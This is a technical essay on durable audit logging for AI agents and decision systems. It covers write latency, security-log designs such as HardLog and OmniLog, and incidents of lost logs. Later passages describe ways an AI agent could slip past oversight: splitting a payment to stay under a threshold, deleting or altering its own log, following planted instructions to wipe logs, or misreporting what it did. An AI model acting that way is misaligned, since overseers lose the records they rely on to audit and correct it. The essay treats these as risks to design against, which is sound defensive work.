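A drive with a low average write time can still take far longer on an occasional write. In *SSD-iq*, Haas, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured nine data-centre drives at a quarter of their rated load for random writes. Micron's 7450 PRO averaged 10 microseconds per write, but the slowest one in a thousand took 10.8 milliseconds or more. An SK Hynix drive averaged 11 microseconds, and the corresponding figure for its slowest writes was about 15 microseconds. The manufacturers' specifications did not show this difference. The Micron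 drives probably have these slow writes because their memory for incoming writes is missing or too small.

On the Micron drive, a service that makes 1,000 writes a second would hit such a delay about once a second. That doesn't matter for a decision due in two seconds. But if the deadline were 5 milliseconds, one decision in a thousand would be late, even if the average delay were short.

Tasks with more steps are more likely to include a slow write. If an AI agent saves a record before each of 50 actions, about 5% of its tasks will include at least one. Waiting for two such drives to each save a copy roughly doubles the share of slow records. If the system sends the record to both drives but waits for only one to confirm, the share falls to about one in a million, provided the drives don't slow down for the same reason. But then only one copy is certain to exist when the agent acts.

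### How long the AI model takes

When a language model makes the decision, generating its response usually takes much longer than making the record. In *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, a July 2026 ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the fastest models took 0.35 and 0.41 seconds to begin their answers. Stronger models with longer inputs take more time. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI measured how long models took to produce their first token, a small unit of text. With step-by-step reasoning turned off and an input of about 50,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds. GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.34 seconds, so it would have missed the bank's two-second deadline before beginning its answer. With about 850,000 tokens, both took more than 15 seconds.

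Reasoning makes the wait for an answer far longer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a wait of 232 seconds before Anthropic's model begins its answer at maximum effort. A 16-millisecond write would add 0.007% to that. Ordinary variation in a model's speed can also exceed the delay added by the record. At 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5's response times typically differed from their median by 0.14 seconds, more than eight times as long as the write, even after Epoch AI took steps to reduce the variation.

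Designers often express the delay from recording as a percentage of the time the model takes. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI coding agents, reports that the system's checks and records add 33.3 milliseconds to a task, or 1.1% of a typical three-second model call. It attributes the delay mainly to durable writes. But in the paper's separate measurements, one log entry took 0.13 milliseconds and one save of the task's state took 0.67 milliseconds, so unless a task makes dozens of these writes, something else causes most of the delay.

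A percentage of the model's time can mislead in both directions. Abolfadl's money-laundering detector decides in about 3 milliseconds, so a 16-millisecond write would make it more than six times slower. Yet the total of 19 milliseconds is only 0.2% of the ten seconds that EU law allows for an instant payment. What matters is how much time is left before the deadline:

time left for the record = deadline − model's response − network − other checks

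Suppose the bank used GPT-6 Sol with 50,000 tokens of account history and a two-second deadline. The first token takes 1.32 seconds, and an answer of 50 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes another 500 milliseconds. That leaves 180 milliseconds for the network, the policy check and the record, so a synchronous write of 4 or even 16 milliseconds still fits. The bank can also save the customer's order and the account history while the model is working, which leaves only the answer and the final decision to write at the end.

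### Deadline or volume

The table compares the delay for one decision with the number of decisions a system can record. The figures come from the measurements and worked cases above, and only the row for groups includes queueing.

| How the system saves the record | Delay for one decision | Share of two seconds | Most decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre drive, one record at a time | 0.025 ms | 0.001% | 40,000 |
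| Google network volume, one at a time | 1.2 ms | 0.06% | 800 |
| Apple computer in the benchmark, one at a time | 4 ms | 0.2% | 240 |
| Consumer drive, one at a time | 5.6 ms | 0.3% | 180 |
| 4-millisecond drive, groups of up to 100 | 4–8 ms | 0.2–0.4% | 25,000 |
| Copy 1,000 km away, one at a time | 14 ms | 0.7% | 70 |

For decisions due in seconds, the number of records a system can write per second is nearly always a tighter limit than the delay each write adds. Better drives or grouped writes can usually raise that limit far enough. A team that turns off synchronous writes because its system can't keep up could often have kept the guarantee they provide by buying a better drive.

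The delay from a secure record matters most when a decision is due within a few milliseconds or less. A program that must answer in 100 microseconds can't wait for the Apple computer's drive or for a copy in another city, and grouping records would make each answer later. It could usually wait for a data-centre drive with capacitors, but its designer would have to decide what happens on the rare occasions when the drive takes 10 milliseconds.

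Delays can also add up when a system waits for several writes in a row. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, distinguishes the decision, the instruction sent, its receipt, the reported action and the observed effect. If a system saved the decision and the instruction separately before release, it would wait for two writes, or about 8 milliseconds on the Apple computer. The receipt, reported action and observed effect occur only after the instruction is sent, so recording them doesn't delay the first action. But an agent that must have the result of one action on disk before it starts the next does have to wait. With three 4-millisecond writes per action, the delay over 50 actions is 0.6 seconds.

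## Choosing which actions must wait for their record

Suppose an AI agent reads 40 documents, drafts a reply to a customer and then issues a refund. A 4-millisecond write before each step adds 168 milliseconds. The operator can instead make only the refund wait, by letting the agent read and draft without delay and then save all 42 records in one write before it issues the refund. This adds about 4 milliseconds.

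A system with seconds to decide can usually save records in groups and make every action wait for its record, so it doesn't need to choose. The choice matters when events far outnumber the writes a system can make, or when a record is safe only once it reaches a slow or distant store. Both problems arise in operating systems' security logs, where researchers have worked out in most detail how to make only some actions wait.

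### HardLog

Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. Investigators use logs of these calls to trace break-ins. An intruder who takes over the whole machine can delete any records still on it, so ideally each record would reach a safe place before its call goes ahead. But a busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second, and sending them one by one is slow. Most audit systems therefore send them in batches, sometimes tens of seconds apart.

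*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) describes a system that sends the records to a separate device. The prototype was a small circuit board with its own drive, plugged into a USB port, and its parts cost $120. The device only adds records, unless an administrator logs in to delete some over an encrypted connection that the monitored computer can relay but not forge.

HardLog handles each call as follows:

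1. It writes a record of the call into a 1-megabyte buffer in the computer's memory.
2. It checks the call against a list. Eleven calls are critical, because attackers typically use them to take control: they start, copy or trace programs, or change permissions. Another 33, such as reading a file or sending data over the network, are non-critical.
3. If the call is non-critical, the program continues at once, and a high-priority background task sends the record shortly afterwards.
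4. If the call is critical, the program waits while HardLog sends the whole buffer, including all earlier non-critical records. It continues when the device confirms that it has them.

The device confirms as soon as the records are in its own memory. Like many data-centre drives, it needs backup power, such as a capacitor, to finish saving them after a power cut.

The non-critical records have a maximum delay:

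longest delay = 2 × time to send a full buffer + a small constant

The time counts twice because a record may arrive just after a transmission has started, and then has to wait for that transmission to finish before its own can begin. Sending a full buffer took about 6 milliseconds, so the total is about 12 milliseconds plus the constant. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with 12 threads that repeatedly made the fastest system call. In 1,000 runs, no record took longer than 15 milliseconds to reach the device. With a 10-megabyte buffer the maximum was 83 milliseconds, so the designer sets the exposure window by choosing the buffer's size. If the buffer fills up, HardLog pauses the programs producing records instead of dropping any.

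HardLog slowed eight common programs by an average of 6.3%. Linux's standard audit software, auditd, never waited for safe storage, but it slowed the same programs by 9.5% because it passes records along less efficiently. The slowdown with HardLog varied widely between programs. Redis, a data store that makes many small reads and writes, ran 48% slower. Most of the programs made fewer than 20 critical calls a second. The mathematics program GNU Octave made 73 and was the only one that ran slower with HardLog than with auditd.

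HardLog's protection depends on several assumptions. The operating system must record events accurately until the attacker takes it over, and records made after that can't be trusted. The attacker must be unable to break into the device or reach it physically. If an attacker takes control through a non-critical call, reaching the buffer must take more than 15 milliseconds, or the last records are lost. An administrator must also empty the device before it fills.

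### What later systems changed

A year later, all three of HardLog's designers helped show that 15 milliseconds was too long. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) needed only about 5 milliseconds to load a simple attack program that overwrote a chosen place in memory. They also compared 164 published attacks with the lists of calls that audit systems record. The lists from earlier research, including HardLog's, covered on average 15.4% of an attack's calls and missed 11 attacks entirely. The attacks used 146 different calls in total, so no short list could have covered them.

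OmniLog has no list of critical calls. Before any call goes ahead, it puts a record of that call into a protected part of the computer's memory, then saves the record to a drive later. A small program with more power than the operating system uses features of the processor to guard that memory. OmniLog slowed real programs by 3.2 to 3.6% on average, less than HardLog did, even though it recorded every call. If securing a record takes little enough time, nobody has to decide which records matter.

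Other researchers have tried to avoid special hardware. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that computes an authentication code for each record as it arises and immediately replaces the key. An intruder can still delete recent records, but an auditor can detect the deletion. *No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2025) describes Venus, which changes how Linux allocates processor time so that programs can't produce records faster than the recorder can store them. Venus lost no records in their tests, though the researchers don't claim a guarantee.

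### Which AI actions are critical

HardLog's critical calls are the ones that could let an attacker reach the log. An AI system can also do serious harm while its log stays intact, so choosing which of its actions must wait for their record requires broader criteria.

| The action | Example | Why its record should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Is irreversible | Sending a payment | Nobody can put it right by reversing it, so any compensation depends on the record |
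| Affects a person's money, rights or safety | Locking a customer's account | The person may contest it and needs to know the grounds |
| Changes permissions | Creating a password, starting another agent | Later actions may depend on it, including attempts to hide something |
| Touches the log | Deleting old records, editing the list of critical actions | It can destroy the evidence of itself |

These criteria decide which actions must wait for their record, but a system should record many other actions too. *Auditable Agents* lists tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and tasks handed to other agents. Most of these records can go into a buffer, as long as the next critical action waits until both the buffer and its own record are saved. The refund in the opening example then can't go out before the records of the 40 documents are saved, and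 an investigator can check whether any of the documents contained planted instructions.

If each action is judged separately, an agent can avoid waiting by splitting a large action into small ones. For example, if only payments above 100 euros had to wait, it could move 4,000 euros in 40 payments of 100. The rule therefore needs a running total, for instance per customer and per hour. OmniLog's comparison also suggests listing the exceptions, such as reading a public web page, and making everything else wait, so that a new tool is treated as critical until somebody has looked at it.

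In HardLog, the administrator sets the list in advance and may move a critical call to the other group if a program makes it too often. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns building the logging to developers and configuring it to the organisations that deploy an agent, each for its own setting. That division suits these criteria because a developer can mark a tool as able to move money, but only the bank knows which accounts pay wages. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

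Ordinary code outside the model can classify each action from the name of the tool and the details of the call. The model should not classify its own actions, because an attacker's instructions could lead it to label a payment as routine. The team that has to make the system faster shouldn't be free to shorten the list of actions that must wait for their record. According to Shaw, Oathpost has a useful rule for a related setting: an agent's role may be stricter than its organisation's default, but never looser. Shaw also cites a draft internet standard for agent logs that requires a record before every high-risk action and every denied one, which would include the blocked transfer.

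### A record in two parts

Even a critical action has to wait for only part of its record, and the outcome can't be recorded until afterwards. The designer can split the record into a short statement of intent, secured before the action is released, and a completion, which later adds the full details and the outcome.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes a logging component for agents that makes separate entries before an action, after it and when it fails. In its short code example, the first entry holds the time, the session, the function name and the word "before", but no amount or recipient, which shows how easily such an entry can record too little. The failure entry doesn't fill in the session, so an investigator would struggle to match it to the first entry.

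Suppose the bank's model had approved the 4,000-euro transfer instead of blocking it. The two parts might look like this, with illustrative sizes in bytes:

| Field | Intent | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | 16 | 16 |
| Time | 8 | 8 |
| Hash of the model and rule versions | 32 | – |
| Customer's order and account history | 32 (hash only) | 20,000 (in full) |
| Action, amount, currency, both account numbers | 80 | – |
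| Score and threshold | 8 | – |
| Explanation of the score | – | 2,000 |
| Payment network's reply | – | 500 |
| Signature | 64 | 64 |
| Total | 240 | 22,588 |

The difference in size saves little time on a fast local drive, but it matters more when the record is sent over a network. At 1,000 decisions a second, the intents need about 2 megabits a second of bandwidth and the completions need about 180. The split also means the transfer doesn't wait for the software to work out an explanation.

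Say the model decides 0.400 seconds after the order arrives. The intent is safe at 0.404, the transfer leaves the bank at 0.405, the network confirms it at 0.900 and the completion is safe at 0.910. If the system dies along the way, an investigator finds the following:

| Time of the crash | What had really happened | What the log holds | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0.404 s | Nothing had left the bank | Neither part | The transfer did not go out |
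| 0.404–0.405 s | Nothing had left the bank | Intent | The transfer may have gone out |
| 0.405–0.900 s | The transfer was on its way | Intent | The transfer may have gone out |
| 0.900–0.910 s | The network had accepted it | Intent | The transfer may have gone out |
| After 0.910 s | The network had accepted it | Both parts | The transfer went out, and why |

The log looks the same in the three middle cases, so the investigator has to ask the payment network about that decision number. There are few such decisions to check, since a bank with 58 payments a second would have about 30 intents without a completion at any moment. An after-the-fact log would not show which records were lost, so the bank would have to compare all its recent payments with the network's.

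The intent alone shows the payment's recipient and amount, which model approved it and by what margin. It doesn't contain the account history, but the hash lets the bank check whether a history it rebuilds later exactly matches the model's input. If they don't match, the hash doesn't show what differs.

One of Shaw's crash tests produced an intent without an action. The database saved an "allow" just before it crashed, but the connection broke before the decision service received the confirmation, so the service refused the request. Shaw concluded from the code that retrying such a request would have created a second record under a new number. A retry should therefore keep the original decision number, so that nobody later counts one refund as two.

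### When the record can't be written

If the disk is full or the database is down, the system can't even save the intent. It can stop, continue without a record, or continue with restricted powers, and somebody has to choose which before the failure happens.

Control AU-5 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems, covers this choice. According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an organisation must decide whom to alert when logging fails, how quickly, and what else to do. The options include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and ceasing to record, so organisations with opposite policies can both comply. A stricter addition, reproduced in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode unless another way of logging exists. A Texas university's policy, TAMU-CC's *AU-5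 Response to Audit Processing Failures*, allows a system to stop recording only with the security office's approval.

Linux and Windows both offer all three responses:

| Response | Linux (auditd) | Windows (CrashOnAuditFail) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unrecorded | "ignore"; "syslog", which sends a warning; "suspend", which stops writing records | 0, the default |
| Continue with restricted powers | "single": only someone at the machine's own console can use it | 2: after a halt, only administrators can log on |
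| Stop | "halt" | 1 |

Linux can also delete the oldest records to make room. The manual man.cx's *auditd.conf* describes settings for places where nobody may use a system that can't record. The log gets its own section of the disk so that other programs can't use up its space. The administrator receives an e-mail when space runs low, the machine goes into single-user mode when it runs lower, and it halts or stays in that mode when the disk is full. But an older OpenStack note gives "suspend" as the default for a full disk, so a team that never checked the setting would have a machine that kept running without saving audit records.

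The Windows values come from Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail*. Windows itself sets value 2 after halting, and an administrator then has to log on, fix the problem and reset the value.

Published advice conflicts on whether a system should shut down when it can no longer write to its audit log. Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* calls for high-security Linux systems to shut down, on the grounds that tracing intruders matters more there than keeping the system running. An older Tenable check for Windows, since deprecated, recommended leaving the shutdown rule off.

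A rule that stops the system when logging fails also needs to be tested. One security requirement for databases, quoted in database maker MongoDB's issue tracker, calls for an immediate halt if audit logging fails and no alternative exists. The tracker links this requirement to a report that MongoDB's server had kept running when it couldn't write its log.

### What each rule offers an attacker

If a system must stop when it can't write to its log, anyone who can block the log can halt the system. Microsoft warns that an attacker could flood the Windows security log to force a shutdown. HardLog has the same weakness. When its storage device is nearly full, it blocks every program that makes a recorded call until the administrator frees space. Ahmad and colleagues expect a computer to produce at most about a gigabyte of records a day, so a 64-gigabyte device should last two months. But a program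 that sent records as fast as the prototype's USB link could carry them, about 240 megabytes a second, would fill it in under five minutes. Ahmad and colleagues suggest limiting how many recorded calls a program may make per second, but leave that to future work.

If a system instead keeps acting when its log fails, an attacker can disable the log and then act unseen. Whether this is more dangerous than stopping depends on what the system does. Stopping is more dangerous for software that cuts off infected servers, because an intruder could fill the log's disk and then spread through the network unopposed. It is also more dangerous for an emergency brake, which could kill someone if it waited for a broken recorder. The choice is less clear for a bank's payment-approval software. If its recorder fails for ten minutes at 58 payments a second, the bank must either refuse about 35,000 payments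 or let them through without a record. Refusing them would usually do less lasting harm, since most customers could pay later.

When recording fails, restricting a system's powers is often better than either extreme, and the list of critical actions shows which powers to withdraw. The network defender can still disconnect a server, because an administrator can reconnect it, but it can't delete files or create accounts until recording works again. The brake is an exception, because a car can't undo a stop but must still be able to stop. The designer could let the brake work without the recorder for the rest of the journey, then prevent the car from starting the next one in automated mode.

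A second, simpler recorder can let an action go ahead during an outage and still leave a record. In Oathpost, each role has a setting for what happens when the decision service doesn't answer. Under "closed", the program refuses the action. Under "open with alert", it first saves a short note, called a gap marker, on its own machine, then goes ahead. Shaw tested this with 17,810 calls, killing the database, the decision service or a supporting data store in most of the runs. No "closed" action ran without a recorded permission, and every "open" one left a decision record or a gap marker. Saving a line of this kind took 0.09 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop, compared with about 13 milliseconds for a full entry in the main log.

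Oathpost's default is "open with alert", so a team has to switch its critical roles to "closed" itself. In 65 cases, an action had both a marker and a decision record because the service decided after the program had stopped waiting. An auditor who added the two lists together would count those actions twice. Shaw didn't test whether the markers survive if the program that writes them also crashes.

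## How records are lost in crashes, overload and attacks

A rule for handling recording failures works only if someone notices them. In September 2024, Microsoft lost customers' security logs for more than two days before noticing. That December, the recorders on a South Korean airliner stopped four minutes before it crashed. Both losses were unintentional, and each has an official account.

### Jeju Air Flight 2216

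On 29 December 2024 a Boeing 737-800 arriving from Bangkok landed on its belly at Muan, overran the runway and hit an embankment. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. The aircraft had a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder. These times come from the official account, the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025):

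| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54:43 | The crew contacts the control tower, which clears the aircraft to land |
| 08:57:50 | The tower warns of birds |
| 08:58:50 | Both recorders stop, at 498 feet and 161 knots |
| 08:58:56 | The crew, now climbing away from the runway, reports a bird strike and declares an emergency |
| 09:02:57 | The aircraft hits the embankment |

The missing 4 minutes and 7 seconds are about 1.5% of the flight. They cover the turn back to the airport, the second approach and the landing without wheels, so neither recorder can show whether the pilots tried to lower the landing gear.

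The preliminary report doesn't explain why the recorders stopped. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* said the leading theory soon after the crash was a complete loss of electrical power, because the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts ended at the same moment. Investigators found feathers and bird blood in both engines. Aviacionline explains that the data recorder on this aircraft model has no battery and stops at once if all engine power fails. An optional independent power supply keeps the voice recorder running for ten minutes after the last engine stops, which would have covered all the missing sound. The Korea Times (2025) noted that several news outlets had reported the aircraft didn't have one.

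Both recorders also stopped in 2002, when a Garuda Indonesia 737 lost both engines in a thunderstorm over Java. Almost everyone survived the emergency landing, Claims Journal (2025) reports, so there were many witnesses. At Muan only two crew members survived. The Muan investigators still had the earlier recordings, security camera film, air traffic control data and the wreckage. These were enough to identify the birds as Baikal teals, but not to recover what the pilots said to each other after the recorders stopped.

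The recorders' memory survived the impact and the fire. If the power theory is right, the weak point was the recorders' power supply, which depended on the engines, whose failure was the most important thing to record. A server that makes decisions can likewise share a power supply with the machine that stores its records.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

Microsoft's cloud services use small programs called monitoring agents (not AI agents) to collect log records, save them on the local machine and upload them to a central platform. Starting at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of these programs stopped uploading. Microsoft had just changed its log collection service to remove a limit, and the change exposed an unrelated bug that made the programs' upload component lock up.

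According to Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*, the programs kept collecting records and saving them locally. Restarting a program fixed the fault and sent the waiting records. But if local storage filled up first, the program overwrote its oldest records, and nobody could recover them.

Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, restarting the programs periodically, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Some services had gaps in their logs until 3 October. The losses affected the sign-in logs of Entra, which controls who can log in to a company's systems, and the data that Sentinel, a security monitoring product, uses to raise alerts. They also affected the log of a service for digitally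 signing software, so Microsoft underbilled some customers.

The program had written all these records to local storage, so they were durable in the ordinary sense, but they were lost because space was limited and the program could not send them elsewhere. The busiest machines would have lost the most. Suppose the local space holds 10 million records and someone restarts the program once a day. A machine producing 5 records a second would take 23 days to fill the space, so it would lose nothing. At 500 a second, the space would fill in five and a half hours, and the machine would lose the oldest 77% of each day's records. Keeping the newest records is sensible for diagnosing a fault, but the oldest ones often show how an intruder first got in.

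Microsoft stated that the incident was unrelated to a security breach and didn't interrupt any service. Customers saw everything working normally, which probably helps explain why the problem was discovered slowly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and hadn't heard from Microsoft. Such a customer could find nothing suspicious in its September sign-in log and wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. A year earlier, US officials had used their logs to discover the theft of more than 60,000 e-mails from the State Department, a Microsoft customer.

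Pareekh Jain, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks*, argued that companies should find and fix such bugs within hours or days. It would help if the central platform ran a simple check that raised an alarm when a machine that normally sends thousands of records an hour stopped sending them. The security company WatchGuard had a similar failure in January 2026. One of its background tasks stopped delivering Microsoft 365 data to its monitoring service on a Saturday afternoon, and the company fixed the problem 56 hours later, late on Monday, according to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026). Only some of the detections depended on that data, and Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working.

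### Why the missing records are rarely a random sample

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples handles 58 payments a second, saves its records half a second late and crashes once a month. Each crash destroys about 29 of the month's 150 million records, a loss rate of only one in 5 million. But if a malformed payment order caused the crash, the record of that order is almost certainly among the 29. The average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of finding the record an investigator needs.

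Records can be lost when the power fails or the log is overloaded. Trouble can cause overload because it tends to produce more events than normal operation does. A password-guessing attack leaves a record for every failed attempt, and a faulty trading program leaves one for every unwanted order. If the log has a fixed size, these new records push out the older ones that show how the trouble began. If the log can't keep up, it has to drop records or slow the system down.

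Some logs can't keep up even with ordinary work. Gandhi and colleagues measured Memcached, a program that many websites use to hold data in memory, and found that it made more than 66,000 system calls a second on each processor core. The records averaged over 300 bytes each. Linux's standard audit software passes its records through an internal connection that could carry only about 32,000 messages a second, even when the messages were much smaller. A one-minute test produced 2.2 gigabytes of logs.

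A network failure can interrupt records that a server sends to another machine. Defenders may cause the failure, because the normal response to an infected server is to disconnect it. Software that disconnects the server within seconds also cuts off its log, just when the contents are most interesting, unless the designer leaves one connection open for records. The server can keep the records on its own disk until someone reconnects it, but the intruder may still control that disk.

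A designer can test for these losses by cutting the power, flooding the log or unplugging the network while decisions are under way, then looking for the record of the last decision before the failure. A test that only counts surviving records could easily miss that this one is gone.

### How many records are at risk

The exposure window determines how many records a crash or an attack can destroy:

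records at risk = events per second × seconds until secured

At 500 events a second, a ten-second window puts 5,000 records at risk. A quarter-second window puts 125 at risk, and HardLog's limit of 15 milliseconds puts about 8 at risk. The table also gives figures for the bank's 58 payments a second and for a much busier system.

| Time until the record is secured | 58 events a second | 500 events a second | 5,000 events a second |
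|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 580 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.25 seconds | 15 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 15 milliseconds | 1 | 8 | 75 |

These are the largest losses if the rate stays constant. A system that sends its records in a batch every ten seconds has none waiting just after a batch and 5,000 just before the next, so an accidental crash would destroy 2,500 on average. An attacker who can choose when to strike would do so just before a batch is sent, destroying all 5,000.

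A burst of events increases both the rate and the delay in the formula. Suppose the log can secure 1,000 records a second and normally receives 500. During an incident, 5,000 a second arrive for ten seconds. The backlog grows by 4,000 a second and reaches 40,000 records, the last of which waits 40 seconds. A team that had calculated from normal traffic that 125 records were at risk would have underestimated the number by a factor of more than 300. The designer should therefore use the highest rate the system could produce in an emergency, and measure the delay at that rate.

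When a record counts as secured also depends on the threat. A record on the local disk is safe from a crash of the program, but an intruder with full control of the machine can delete it. For attacks, the window ends only when the record is somewhere the intruder can't reach, or when a checkpoint makes its removal detectable. With a minute between checkpoints, even the bank that writes each record before it answers has up to 3,480 records at risk from an intruder or a dishonest administrator.

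Few of those records would matter to an investigator, but the last ones before a takeover usually matter most, because they may show how it happened. Even 8 records can be too many to lose, since the simple attack by Gandhi and colleagues took a third of HardLog's 15 milliseconds. Instead of just counting records, the designer has to compare the window with the time between the first event that reveals the attack and the intruder taking control of the log.

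A crash can also cast doubt on the records that survive. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) describes how an auditor should treat a log after a crash. If the machine's temporary memory can hold 125 records, up to 125 new ones may have vanished, and the last 125 in the file may be damaged because the machine was still updating them. The auditor therefore has to treat 250 records as unreliable.

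An intruder can remove records and then crash the machine so that the gap looks like an accident. Research published in 2017 showed that every secure logging scheme then in existence was vulnerable to this. Operators can make tampering easier to distinguish from an accident by limiting how many recent records a crash can destroy. If an ordinary crash can destroy at most 8 records, a gap of 500 needs another explanation.

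### How often investigators find the logs missing

Companies that investigate computer break-ins for their customers often lack the logs they need. *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026), from Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, found insufficient logging in 42% of the group's cases that quarter, up from 18% in the previous one. Some of the servers that control logins kept their security logs for only a few hours. Other machines overwrote their records before anyone copied them, and some stored them only on the device, where intruders deleted them. In several cases Cisco Talos could not establish how the intruders got in or how much data they had taken.

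*Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, examines 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. It doesn't give the share with missing logs, but it ranks missing logs between two other weaknesses found in 59% and 29% of cases. The main cause was that the logs weren't available at all. Cases in which the system hadn't kept logs long enough doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that by default keep records for seven days, and sometimes for only 24 hours.

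Intruders had typically been inside the network for three days when someone detected them. A firewall that keeps 24 hours of records would therefore have lost the beginning of the attack in at least half of the cases, even if someone copied the log immediately on detection. The log would be more likely to cover the end of the attack, because intruders typically stole data less than two hours before detection. In 42% of its cases, Sophos found that the intruder had used stolen or guessed login details but could not tell how the intruder had obtained them. It blames missing records for many of these cases.

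Neither report states how often intruders deleted logs on purpose, but an earlier Sophos study did, according to Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases*. Logs were missing in nearly 42% of the study's cases, and attackers had switched them off or wiped them in 82% of those, or about a third of all cases.

All these figures describe organisations that needed help, and 84% of those in the newer Sophos report had fewer than 1,000 employees. A large bank probably keeps better logs. Cisco Talos' increase from 18% to 42% in three months may also reflect a different mix of cases more than a real deterioration. Even at 18%, though, nearly one investigation in five had the problem. Cisco Talos recommends keeping at least 90 days of logs and sending them off the device. This protects against both deletion and short storage times, so an operator doesn't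 need to know which is more common.

### Attacks that the settings never record

An intact log can contain nothing about an attack if someone configured it to ignore the relevant events. Gandhi and colleagues compared seven sets of logging rules using 164 attacks they had collected. The best set, which came from earlier research, missed 11 of the attacks. Five of the other sets came from security standards, including one for US defence contractors, and one came from Microsoft's Defender product.

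Five of the seven rule sets would have recorded nothing from more than 40% of the 164 attacks. The worst missed 122 completely. Microsoft's rules missed 80 and covered 10.2% of an attack's system calls on average. The attacks were demonstrations whose creators hadn't tried to avoid the log, so a careful intruder could probably do better.

The researchers compared lists of calls but didn't test whether an analyst could have recognised the attacks. A few revealing records may be enough to identify an attack, so covering 10% of the calls doesn't mean detecting 10% of the attacks. But if the rules cover none of an attack's calls, an analyst can't detect it from the log, however quickly and safely the log stores other calls.

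Recording every call, the obvious remedy, is very slow with the standard Linux software. Its overhead on Memcached was as high as 261%. Memcached still lost a third of its speed when the researchers discarded each record immediately after creating it, so storage was only part of the problem. The software writes long text records and passes them all through one shared queue.

OmniLog can record every call because it uses short records and gives each processor core its own queue. It also intercepts restarts so that it can first save the records still waiting in protected memory. OmniLog protects each record from intruders before protecting it from crashes, the opposite order to the bank's system.

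AI products can have similar gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) tested Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, against the documentation's list of administrative actions logged by default. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of action left no record: changing how users log in to the agent, changing the settings for its conversation log, sharing the agent and publishing a new version.

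Anyone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. A second log of conversations wouldn't have captured what the anonymous users did, because it covered only users who had logged in. Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025 and confirmed in October that all four actions appeared in the log. By mid-November two of them, the changes to logins and to the conversation log, were again missing some or all of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault.

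A team that had checked the log in October and then relied on it would not have noticed when the problem returned. Teams need to test the log regularly by performing each action that should leave a record and then looking for the record. Switching off a log is the action to test most often, because it may cause every later gap.

### When an AI agent can write to its own log

The changes Datadog tested required a person with editing rights, but some AI agents have comparable rights. A coding agent, for example, may be able to edit any file in its working folder, which may include the log of its actions.

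Research on secure logs usually assumes that the system records events correctly until an intruder takes it over. There may be no takeover when an agent can write to its own log, because the operator has already given it access. Its records are therefore at risk for as long as that access lasts. Suppose an agent works for two hours and takes an action every five seconds. If its log is in its working folder, the agent can still change all 1,440 records when it finishes. If a separate service receives each record within a quarter of a second and the agent can't alter it there, at most one record is at risk at any time.

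An AI agent can delete records without intending to hide anything. If a user asks it to free disk space, it may delete the largest files, which may well be logs. Instructions an attacker planted in a document could also lead it to delete logs. An agent that writes its own log entries can also be wrong about what it did, because a language model's account of its actions is generated text like the rest of its output.

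It is therefore safer for the program that carries out the agent's requests to write the record, under an account the agent can't use. For a refund, that program gets the amount and the recipient from the request. The agent's explanation is still worth keeping in a separate field labeled as the agent's statement. If the program recorded a refund of 4,000 euros and the agent reported one of 400, someone should investigate the difference.

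This arrangement has a gap when one of the agent's tools can run any command on the computer. The program records the command, but a single command can start a script that changes hundreds of files. To see those changes, the operator needs a log kept by the operating system, and the agent must not have the administrator rights to switch that log off.

Read access to the log can also put records at risk. Avizheh and colleagues studied an insider who chooses the events that go into the log, sees the log after each one, and later takes over the machine and crashes it. An AI agent that can read its own log already has the first two abilities, since its actions produce the entries. An earlier scheme protected records by encrypting and shuffling them, but this insider could compare the log before and after each entry to work out where the new record had gone. Avizheh and colleagues proved that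 no scheme can stop such an insider if it relies only on a secret key held by the auditor. The machine also needs a small protected memory that the insider can't read before the takeover. An agent that needs to look up its earlier actions can use a separate, delayed copy of the log.

### Records written after a takeover

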